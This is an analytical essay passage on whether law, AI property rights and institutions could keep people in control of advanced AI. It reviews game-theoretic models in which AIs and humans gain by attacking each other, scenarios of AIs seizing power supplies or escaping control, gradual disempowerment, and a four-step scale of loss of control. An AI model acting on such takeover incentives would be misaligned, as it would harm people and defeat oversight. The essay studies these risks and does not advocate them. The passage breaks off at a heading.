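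Perhaps the law could restrain AI systems as it can restrain presidents. AI systems would not have to share human values, and people would not have to match them in intelligence, as long as everyone lived under the same rules. Dividing power would add a further safeguard, because anyone who wanted to overturn the rules would have to defeat courts, legislatures, armies and rival AI systems at the same time. People could then stay in control even if developers never learned to give AI systems reliably good values.

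### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argues that people should care most whether potential neighbours accept a law that settles disputes well enough to keep them from robbery and revolution. If robots got what they wanted mainly through trade, people wouldn't need to care much what the robots wanted. He compares people in a later era, when robots are vastly more capable, to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect property. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with people, he expects that human savings would buy a comfortable life, though not a central role.

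Hanson considers relying on institutions easier than guaranteeing good values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who ideally wanted people to be able to prove that AI systems, and any systems they built, would always have benign values. Hanson would rather have older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties, under enforced contracts. A reader objected that property is only a social convention.

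*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, describes when a stronger party would seem to gain by breaking the convention of respecting property. A machine gains by taking a person's property if the property's value to the machine, minus the cost of taking it, is greater than the value of what the person would otherwise produce with it. Suppose a field is worth 100 to a machine, and its owner grows crops worth 60. The machine should leave the owner alone if taking the field costs more than 40. If the owner's work is worth nothing, taking the field would have to cost more than 100 to deter the machine.

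One way to raise *C* is for people and machines to share the same laws. Machines that robbed people would damage the courts and registries that protected the machines' own property, and each might fear being robbed next. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson admits that everyone else could always agree to enslave or exterminate a small group, as people could do to retirees today. He therefore wants uploads (software copies of human minds) to live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else.

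History gives this argument mixed support. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. As Hanson would predict, robbing a minority was expensive, but the expense did not stop the Inquisition from doing it.

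The United States suffered less for making an exception. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia distributed the land by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the US army drove the Cherokee west. Thousands died on the journey. White Americans' property remained secure. Hanson could answer that the Cherokee were a separate nation outside the shared legal order, but the Portuguese merchants were subjects of the same king as the inquisitors. A legal system can evidently protect most owners while officials rob a group they can easily identify, and human owners would be very easy to tell from machines.

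### Rights that give machines something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would give AI systems legal rights of their own. Their proposal, which first appeared in 2024, concerns systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with human ones and are strong enough to have some chance in a fight. Under present law a company owns such a system and may delete or retrain it at will. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

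| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

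Threats of punishment do little to change this, because a system that already expects deletion has almost nothing to lose. A right not to be switched off arbitrarily might not work either, because it only transfers value from humans to AIs. To make peace attractive to both sides, the transfer must give the AIs more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000. These shares total more than 4,000, so the transfer can work if a one-sided attack yields 5,000 but not if it yields 3,999. AIs might also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that left them so much worse off.

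Salib and Goldstein prefer the rights to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. The two sides could not enforce a contract against war, because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case. But a court can enforce small exchanges, each of which benefits both sides. In the model, each side gains 3 per exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it would gain from even a successful surprise attack.

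This result is more sensitive than they suggest to discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains. They leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If *δ* is lower, no number of exchanges is enough.

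The same limit applies to the chance that trade continues. If, after each exchange, there is more than a 1 in 1,667 chance that the AIs will have no further use for people, a successful surprise attack is worth more to them than the trade they can expect. Salib and Goldstein say the payoffs are only illustrative. But whatever the payoffs, the incentive for peace comes from future trade, so it could disappear well before trade stops.

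Even if trade is worth more than war, each side must trust the other to see this. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore also value legal rights as a signal that people intend to cooperate. They cite evidence that trade encourages peace. One study found that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received stocks to trade, including some Palestinian stocks, became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. These studies make the mechanism plausible, but they involve groups that could not cheaply replace each other.

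### What people would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme fails if human labour loses all value to AIs, but they hope comparative advantage will prevent this. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice could prepare it herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower. An AI might similarly hire people to maintain its computers and keep its own chips for more valuable work.

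Whether a machine would hire people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of advanced chips, it could gain by hiring people, because they don't consume chips. But people do consume energy, so if the machine is short of energy and can do every job more efficiently than people, it would prefer to keep the energy for itself. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such a machine would have a strong incentive to take over all power production and let people starve.

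Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. It didn't save America's working horses and mules, whose numbers fell by nearly nine tenths between about 1915 and 1960. A horse in 1950 could pull a plough as well as earlier horses could, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Around 1915, crops for horses and mules took up roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, and tractors freed that land to grow food for people. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that machines might displace human workers in the same way.

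Horses, however, never owned property or voted. They couldn't learn a new trade, bargain over their feed or influence how many foals their owners bred. If horses had owned their pastures, they could have lived on the rent after tractors replaced them. Their decline therefore shows what can happen to creatures that live entirely by the value of their work and have no institutions to protect them. It doesn't show that human owners would suffer the same fate if they kept their property. The United States now has roughly 7 million horses, more than in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

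Salib and Goldstein want the law to keep human work useful and deter war. AI systems with rights would also have duties, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. They might also have to report how they used computing power. Fines would depend on how much an offence helped a system escape control, rather than on the immediate harm it caused. To deter AIs, people might build an off switch that worked only some of the time, or a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt AIs much more than people.

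Such measures could prevent a war and still leave people with very little. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. But if the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76%, and humans only 4%. Both sides could still do better by settling, but humans would have reason to accept any share above 4%.

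The proposal would let machines own property but not vote, like foreign companies and immigrants who are not citizens. Governments rarely tax such outsiders so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would drive away useful business. In an economy run by machines, people might be the outsiders. Their property would then be safe for the same reason only if they still had something useful to offer.

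### Why institutions have served people

Salib and Goldstein worry mainly about a fight between humans and AIs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control gradually, without a fight. Governments, markets and cultures have served human interests partly because people vote, buy and protest, but also because these institutions have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting. If machines replaced people in these roles, the institutions could keep running while serving people less and less. This could happen even if no machine wanted power, so doubts about whether machines would want it don't refute the argument.

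In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies produce coffee for people because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI systems did the work, that income would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI, as Hendrycks argued. Companies that did so would also avoid the taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers but not to software. If people expected machines to take over a profession, fewer would train for it, which would make the remaining workers easier to replace.

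Rising wages might give people a false sense of security. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first but collapse before machines can do every task.

States depend on people for money and force. A government that taxes wages has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated police and weapons might carry out such an order, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it began. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens and politicians would need other AI systems to understand them.

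Culture is the hardest of the three to measure. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if machines could create ideas and pass them to other machines.

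Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and both the posts and the articles entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining. The case therefore shows that machines can take part in cultural change, but it doesn't show that culture no longer needs people.

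### How one loss speeds up the others

A healthy institution might correct a failing one, as governments regulate companies and voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can also influence one another in harmful ways. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

Suppose automation leaves most people without wages, so the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost income, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it. A government that ignores them loses little revenue and can threaten to cut their payments. The companies have a reason to lobby for lower taxes and fewer limits on automation. If people also get their news, advice and companionship from these companies' products, they may find it harder to organise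 against the companies. Weaker opposition leads to weaker limits, so the companies can automate more and gain more money for lobbying.

Giving the government more power over the companies wouldn't necessarily break this cycle. A state that regulated AI-generated news and entertainment to protect citizens from manipulation would also gain power over what they read. More direct democracy would make the state more responsive, but anyone who could influence public opinion could then sway the state more easily.

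The weakest step in this argument is from most people losing influence to humanity losing it. If AI systems obey their owners, the result might be rule by a few thousand rich shareholders and officials. That would be a disaster for everyone else, but some humans would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners could keep control for long, because AI systems would do too much work, too quickly, for anyone to supervise. Owners who insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to owners who didn't. This is plausible for routine decisions in competitive markets, but less obvious for a monopolist or a dictator, who has fewer rivals to keep up with and strong reasons to keep a veto.

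### Whether being needed protects people

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel notes that nearly everyone who has lived in a state, since the first states arose about 5,000 years ago, had rulers they could not vote out. Democracies in which most adults can vote became common only in the last two centuries, as industry spread. One explanation he discusses is that industrial economies gave ordinary people more leverage, because workers could strike and conscripts could mutiny. If so, automating work and armies might remove what made democracy common.

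Garfinkel's argument is a good reason not to treat democracy as the natural end point of political history. But the effect of industry is hard to separate from the effects of literacy, imitation and the outcomes of the world wars, because they all occurred in the same period. India became a democracy when most of its people were still farmers. Democracy might also survive the loss of the conditions that produced it, because voters, parties and courts have reasons to defend it once it exists.

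States that live on oil revenue offer a more direct test, because they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and several other factors. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Oil wealth may also raise incomes without the changes in education and work that usually accompany industrial growth.

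Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparisons between countries can mislead, because a country may have both oil and a dictator for reasons that lie in its earlier history. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In general the countries did not, and some results suggested that this income helped democracy.

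Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over revenue that had gone to foreign companies. This fits the idea that money weakens accountability when rulers control it directly, but a pattern that holds only for recent decades is weaker evidence about a very different future. It may also matter a great deal whether democracy comes before the oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one.

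The comparison with oil states understates the risk from AI in one way and overstates it in another. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, so their rulers depend on people more than the rulers of a fully automated state would. But a ruler can take control of a few oil fields more easily than an AI industry spread across many companies and countries.

Qatar is a hard case for the view that being needed protects people. Citizens are only about a tenth of its population, and migrants do most of the work. Most citizens live comfortably although the economy needs little of their labour, while the migrants it depends on have far fewer rights. Plantations also depended on slaves. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, serfdom gradually disappeared in England, but landowners in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants to the land more tightly.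 Workers gained from scarcity only where they could leave or refuse to work. The loss that Kulveit and colleagues expect is better described as a loss of the power to withhold something than as a loss of usefulness.

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep their rights without working. They own houses and shares, they usually vote at higher rates than the young, and rich countries spend on average about 8% of their output on public pensions. But younger workers accept this partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and neither reason would apply to machines. The judges, police officers and tax collectors who uphold pensioners' claims are also human. The example shows that a society can protect members whose work it doesn't need, as long as other humans enforce the rules.

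### Protections that do not depend on work

People can keep property, votes and legal rights without working. Someone with shares in an AI company can receive dividends even if nobody would hire them. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that ownership isn't enough to preserve power, since English landowners lost theirs to industrial entrepreneurs despite their initial wealth. The landowners' fate is less alarming than that of the horses, because many of them stayed rich for generations. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz raise the more serious possibility that machines multiply until competition for resources makes necessities unaffordable, while people become too weak to defend their property.

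Human wealth could also fall behind without any theft. Suppose people directly control 90% of all wealth and machine-run companies effectively control the rest. If human wealth grows by 3% a year after people have paid for what they consume, and the companies reinvest enough to grow by 10%, the human share falls below half in 34 years and to about 1.2% after a century. By then, people would be about 19 times as rich as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but direct very little of the economy. A law that kept the companies' profits in human hands would prevent it, if people could still enforce that law.

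Norway's experience suggests that the best time to spread ownership is before a new source of income becomes dominant. If a public fund held shares in AI companies and every citizen had an equal, permanent claim on it, more people would have a reason to defend it. But a government could still cancel the payments, so the fund would need courts and elections that the government couldn't ignore.

Enforcement is harder, because it has always needed people. One option is to reserve some jobs for humans because humans can refuse to do them. For example, soldiers could keep the final decision to use weapons, judges could keep the power to free prisoners, and local officials could count ballots by hand. This would cost money and slow decisions down. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following them, the greater the incentive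 to evade them. A country that adopted such limits alone might also fall behind its rivals, so international agreement is important.

Another proposal, from the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is to train AI systems to follow the law even when their owners tell them to break it. An automated police force that refused unlawful orders to arrest opposition leaders would replace a safeguard that human officers now provide. But Hanson preferred law partly because it seemed not to require machines with good values, and this proposal requires machines that value the law. Training them to do so may be easier than getting them to agree with everything people want, but people would still have to verify that the training had worked.

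Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to own property so that they have something to lose, while Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership so that people keep more influence. Property rights make most sense for AI systems that people can no longer safely switch off. If people can still switch a system off, giving it property means giving up some control in return for protection they don't yet need.

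Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. They recognise that withdrawing the rights could be difficult, but they expect people to unite against AI rights if AIs do something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. In the slow decline of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there might be no such event. If a law granted AIs property rights for a fixed period, the rights would expire unless a new vote renewed them, even if nothing frightening had happened.

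Control of chip production could remain a deterrent even after human labour had lost its value. Workers have had leverage because they could withhold something their employers needed, and people who controlled the supply of chips or electricity could do the same to machines. This would work only if they could cut off the supply without help from the systems they were trying to restrain, and if those systems had no replacement for it.

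## Whether gradual change leaves time to correct course

Public investment funds, human vetoes and time-limited rights for machines all need new laws, which usually take years to pass. That delay may not matter if AI spreads slowly, because people would see the harm it did while they still held most of the power, and could then ban some uses and redesign others. Companies sold cars for more than half a century before any government made drivers wear seat belts, but governments eventually acted, and driving became far safer. Someone who expects AI to follow the same course can accept that it threatens human control in principle and still expect people to stay in control.

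This objection holds only if AI spreads slowly and people use the extra time to protect their control. The evidence for a slow spread is fairly good so far, but it is much less clear that people would use the time this way.

### Invention, products and adoption

The best-known case that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

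They separate several stages that forecasts about AI often merge. Invention is the improvement of AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a large advance in AI methods can leave most of the economy unchanged for years.

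Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, hired and trained workers differently, and gave them more autonomy.

AI also advances more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and adjustment, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for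 sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that failures like this make people cautious about using complex models for important decisions. They are probably right, but hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers measured how badly it performed.

Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

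In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They write that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. This part of the argument matters most for human control, because it means that many decisions lie between a new ability and its effect on society, and each gives somebody a chance to intervene. They add that many limits on what AI systems can do are external, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

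In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits. It expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, in a loop that ends with systems so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do no longer apply.

Much depends on whether the external limits would also slow such systems. Drug trials would probably still be slow. But a more intelligent machine might greatly shorten the reorganisation that took factory owners decades of trial and error, and a new firm that relied on AI from the start would have no old routines to replace. The 40 years that electricity took are therefore better evidence of how long people take to reorganise work than of how long capable machines would take.

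### What they have added since 2025

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he still expects the transformation to take decades. But he and Kapoor have become more explicit about the problems that a slow transformation won't solve.

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay recommended resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main defence against catastrophes. In their 2025 guide, they say they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for harms spread thinly across society. Such harms are hard to foresee. Many people predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say has not happened. Few expected that so many people would form relationships with chatbots, or that a chatbot's flattery might reinforce a user's delusions. People who wait for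 harm before acting may therefore miss it because they are watching for a different kind.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that slow adoption will make AI's effects on jobs gradual but offers no protection against misuse. A bank may need years to reorganise itself around AI, but a criminal can start using AI to attack the bank at once. The paper doesn't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and it lists schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems most at risk.

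Narayanan and Kapoor also call governments' work on resilience "underwhelming" and blame slow procedures and too many points where someone can block a decision, especially in the United States. This is a problem for anyone who relies on gradual change, because they want ordinary policymaking to correct the harms but think the government best placed to do so is bad at making policy.

Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's abilities has changed less. When Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt, they and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still counted the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone for very long periods on some tasks. This is consistent with their thesis, which is about how fast society changes, not how fast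 AI improves. But they warn that if the thesis is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong, in which case a government that planned for decades of adjustment might have only a few years.

### Damage that builds up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that even if AI spreads slowly, it could lead to a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers. On what she calls the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She distinguishes this from the decisive hypothesis, on which the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing power.

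Kasirzadeh explains the accumulative path with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads along connections, as when one failed power station overloads its neighbours. Feedback amplifies the disturbance, and past a certain threshold the whole system changes abruptly, as a glass shatters under rising pressure. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which are so closely connected that damage to one can spread to the others.

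Her main example is a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, constant surveillance makes people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might be able to manage each problem by itself, but the combination leaves it unable to cope with a shock it would once have survived.

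This matters for the objection because people waiting for one unmistakable warning would instead get hundreds of small ones, each with its own local explanation. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems trivial. The comparison is apt because warming has continued despite decades of clear warnings.

Kasirzadeh's scenario shows that a slow path to catastrophe is coherent, but not that it is likely, because she stipulates that the harms arise together and that responses to them fail. Institutions stop running in her scenario, whereas in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they keep running but stop serving people.

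The two dangers may need opposite remedies. Backup systems and spare capacity make institutions harder to disrupt, which would help in her 2040 scenario. But if those institutions had already stopped serving people, the same measures would make them harder to change.

### Whether people would resist

Kasirzadeh likens accumulating risk to the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. Real frogs usually try to get out once the water becomes uncomfortable, and the philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks societies would too. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the others worse. He argues that they leave out the opposite kind, in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it.

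One such reaction is people's response to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people may blame AI for lay-offs that had other causes, and this can still lead to a law.

Beliefs can then turn into organised action. Jedlička's examples range from the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He imagines future politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and movements of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. In one study he describes, children formed strong bonds with simple, non-verbal robots within days, and adults who grew up with such attachments might defend AI. Others might resist it, because people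 tend to fight for a freedom when they feel they are losing it.

He also doubts that disempowerment would follow the same path in every country, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both the technology and public discussion of it.

Jedlička overstates his case slightly, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and does include resistance. In her account, citizens object to surveillance and their governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider protest, and argue that automated policing could suppress it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether resistance would succeed.

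Past resistance to automation has had mixed results. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI after striking for almost five months, because the studios still needed human writers. Better AI could remove that leverage, so resistance is likely to work best early, but at that stage the harm is still small and fewer people have a reason to join.

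Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could also weaken control. Early choices about a technology can become very hard to reverse, as with the width of Britain's railway tracks, which Parliament largely settled in 1846. He accepts that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades or fix a society's path permanently. Violent conflict over AI would also be the kind of disruption that wears down a society in Kasirzadeh's account.

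In a simple model, erratic change raises the risk that a society permanently loses control, while a tendency to recover lowers it. Suppose a society starts ten steps from the point at which it can no longer regain control, and each year it moves one step closer or one step further away, with equal probability. It has about a 32% chance of reaching that point within a century. If conflict makes the path more erratic, so that each yearly move is two steps instead of one, the chance rises to about 62%. If resistance instead gives each one-step move a 60% chance of being away from that point, the chance of ever reaching it is below 2%.

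An uneven course of events therefore doesn't protect people from losing control permanently. They are safer only if their responses reliably move them towards recovery. Jedlička gives reasons to expect strong responses, but he doesn't show or claim that they would have this effect. He calls the outcomes of such conflicts indeterminate and says that people could still lose control permanently, even if they coexisted peacefully with AI.

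His most useful idea for the objection is the "social singularity", the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. If people act on what they expect, they don't have to wait for the damage, and a widespread belief that humans will lose control might prevent that loss.

### Capability, adoption and law

Figures from the past few years give a rough idea of how much time people have.

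| What changed | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that leading AI systems complete about half the time | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 35 months |
| Share of US firms using AI | About 18% (November 2025) | About 22% (July 2026) | 8 months |
| From proposing the EU AI Act to the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 months |
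| From proposing the EU AI Act to its duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 80 and 88 months |

The task lengths are METR's estimates of how long the same work takes a skilled person. They grew roughly 200-fold, doubling about every four and a half months. The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its calculations in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The increase to date is probably larger, since Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since February, including two that Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* discussed in November 2026.

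The share of American firms using AI has grown by about half a percentage point a month, according to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in early 2031, though they could reach that level sooner because technologies often spread fastest in the middle of their rise. Even so, this is much closer to the gradual change Narayanan and Kapoor predicted than to a sudden transformation.

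Comparing the 200-fold increase directly with the rise from 18 to 22% would be misleading, because task length has no upper limit, while the share of firms can't exceed 100%. The survey also counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has handed over its accounts. A society could become dependent on AI even if many small businesses never used it, provided the banks, armies and ministries did.

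The delay in the law is easier to interpret. The European Commission wrote its proposal more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. GPT-4 had been on the market for 41 months before regulators could fine its developer under those rules. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, the first of them by 16 months. If task lengths kept doubling at the same rate, they would grow about 11-fold in those 16 months.

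Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the Act's strict requirements for high-risk AI as one of the speed limits on the use of AI. The postponement leaves other limits in place, such as the rules for medical devices. But it shows that legislators can loosen a limit before it has slowed the use of AI.

Slow institutions give people time to correct course in some areas and delay the correction in others. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, that the last and slowest stage is adaptation, when whole industries change and sometimes laws too. A slow regulator holds AI back where it needs official permission, as in medicine, and people have time to study it. But chatbots and most uses of AI in office work need no permission, so a slow legislature leaves their harms uncorrected. Companies can react faster, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026,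 but they can also reverse such decisions without asking anyone.

### When slowness helps

Whether gradual change leaves time to correct course depends on how fast a harm grows compared with how fast people respond. A harm that doubles every ten years and one that doubles every year might both look gradual from one month to the next. But over the 64 months it took the EU to gain the power to fine AI providers, the first would grow by less than half and the second about 40-fold.

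Regulators can respond very quickly when a problem is easy to see and to fix. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, American share prices fell by nearly a tenth and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as an example of successful regulation, because automated trading probably contributed to the crash and regulators introduced new curbs afterwards. They approved the first of these, automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, within five weeks. Everyone had seen the crash on their screens, and it had clearly happened in the trading system, although experts argued for years about the exact cause. Exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades, and a five-minute pause cost traders very little.

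Those features suggest that slow change would help people keep control of AI under four conditions. People must be able to see the harm and trace it to something they can change. The harm must also be reversible, and people must correct it before they depend too heavily on its cause. Climate change meets the first two conditions reasonably well and the last two badly. Much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries, and economies already ran on fossil fuels by the time governments took the problem seriously.

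A gradual loss of control to AI might be hard to correct. If incomes were rising and services improving, the loss would be hard to notice. It would also be hard to trace, since a ministry might listen less to citizens because of a bad minister, a tight budget or its new AI software. It would become harder to reverse as experienced staff retired and nobody trained replacements.

Dependence is the most serious problem because it can grow without causing any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are now obvious. An organisation can know that a system works badly and still be unable to replace it. In air traffic control, this is because planes have to keep landing every day while the work goes on.

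Slow change lets people measure their dependence on AI, which a sudden takeover would not. A government could test each year how long its tax office or hospitals would take to become able to run without their AI systems. If a tax office could return to human staff within six months today but would need five years by 2035, people would have lost some control over it, even if the office had never made a mistake.

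## Losing control of an AI system and losing control of the planet

People use the phrase "loss of control" for losing control of one AI system and for losing control of the planet. If a tax office could no longer work without its AI software, officials would have lost some control over one system, but humans would still decide what happened to the planet. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, by some definitions, even a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules counts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano meant something far larger when he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

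### A scale with four steps

The scale below ranks cases by outcome, which is one way to separate these meanings. It ignores what a system was trying to do, because outcomes are easier to check than motives.

| Step | Outcome | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepping | A system exceeds its authority | Compare the record of its actions with its instructions and permissions |
| Failed stop | Its operators cannot stop it promptly | Measure how long they take to notice, and how long to stop it once they try |
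| Independence | It can keep running without human supplies of power, chips and repair | Estimate how long it would run if people withheld all three |
| Irreversibility | Humanity can no longer reverse the outcome | Ask whether people, acting together, could still change course by any known means |

Overstepping and failed stops concern one system and the people who run it, while irreversibility concerns the course of the world. Independence connects the two, because a system that needs nothing from people leaves them no physical way to stop it.

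People could lose control without these steps happening in order. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. For example, a system that helped start a nuclear war might run out of electricity within days, but the war would still be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could also come to depend on AI systems until they can no longer change course, even if every system does what it is told.

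An irreversible event must also be large to count as losing control of the planet. A data theft can't be undone, for example, but it leaves humanity as able to direct events as before.

### What official definitions include

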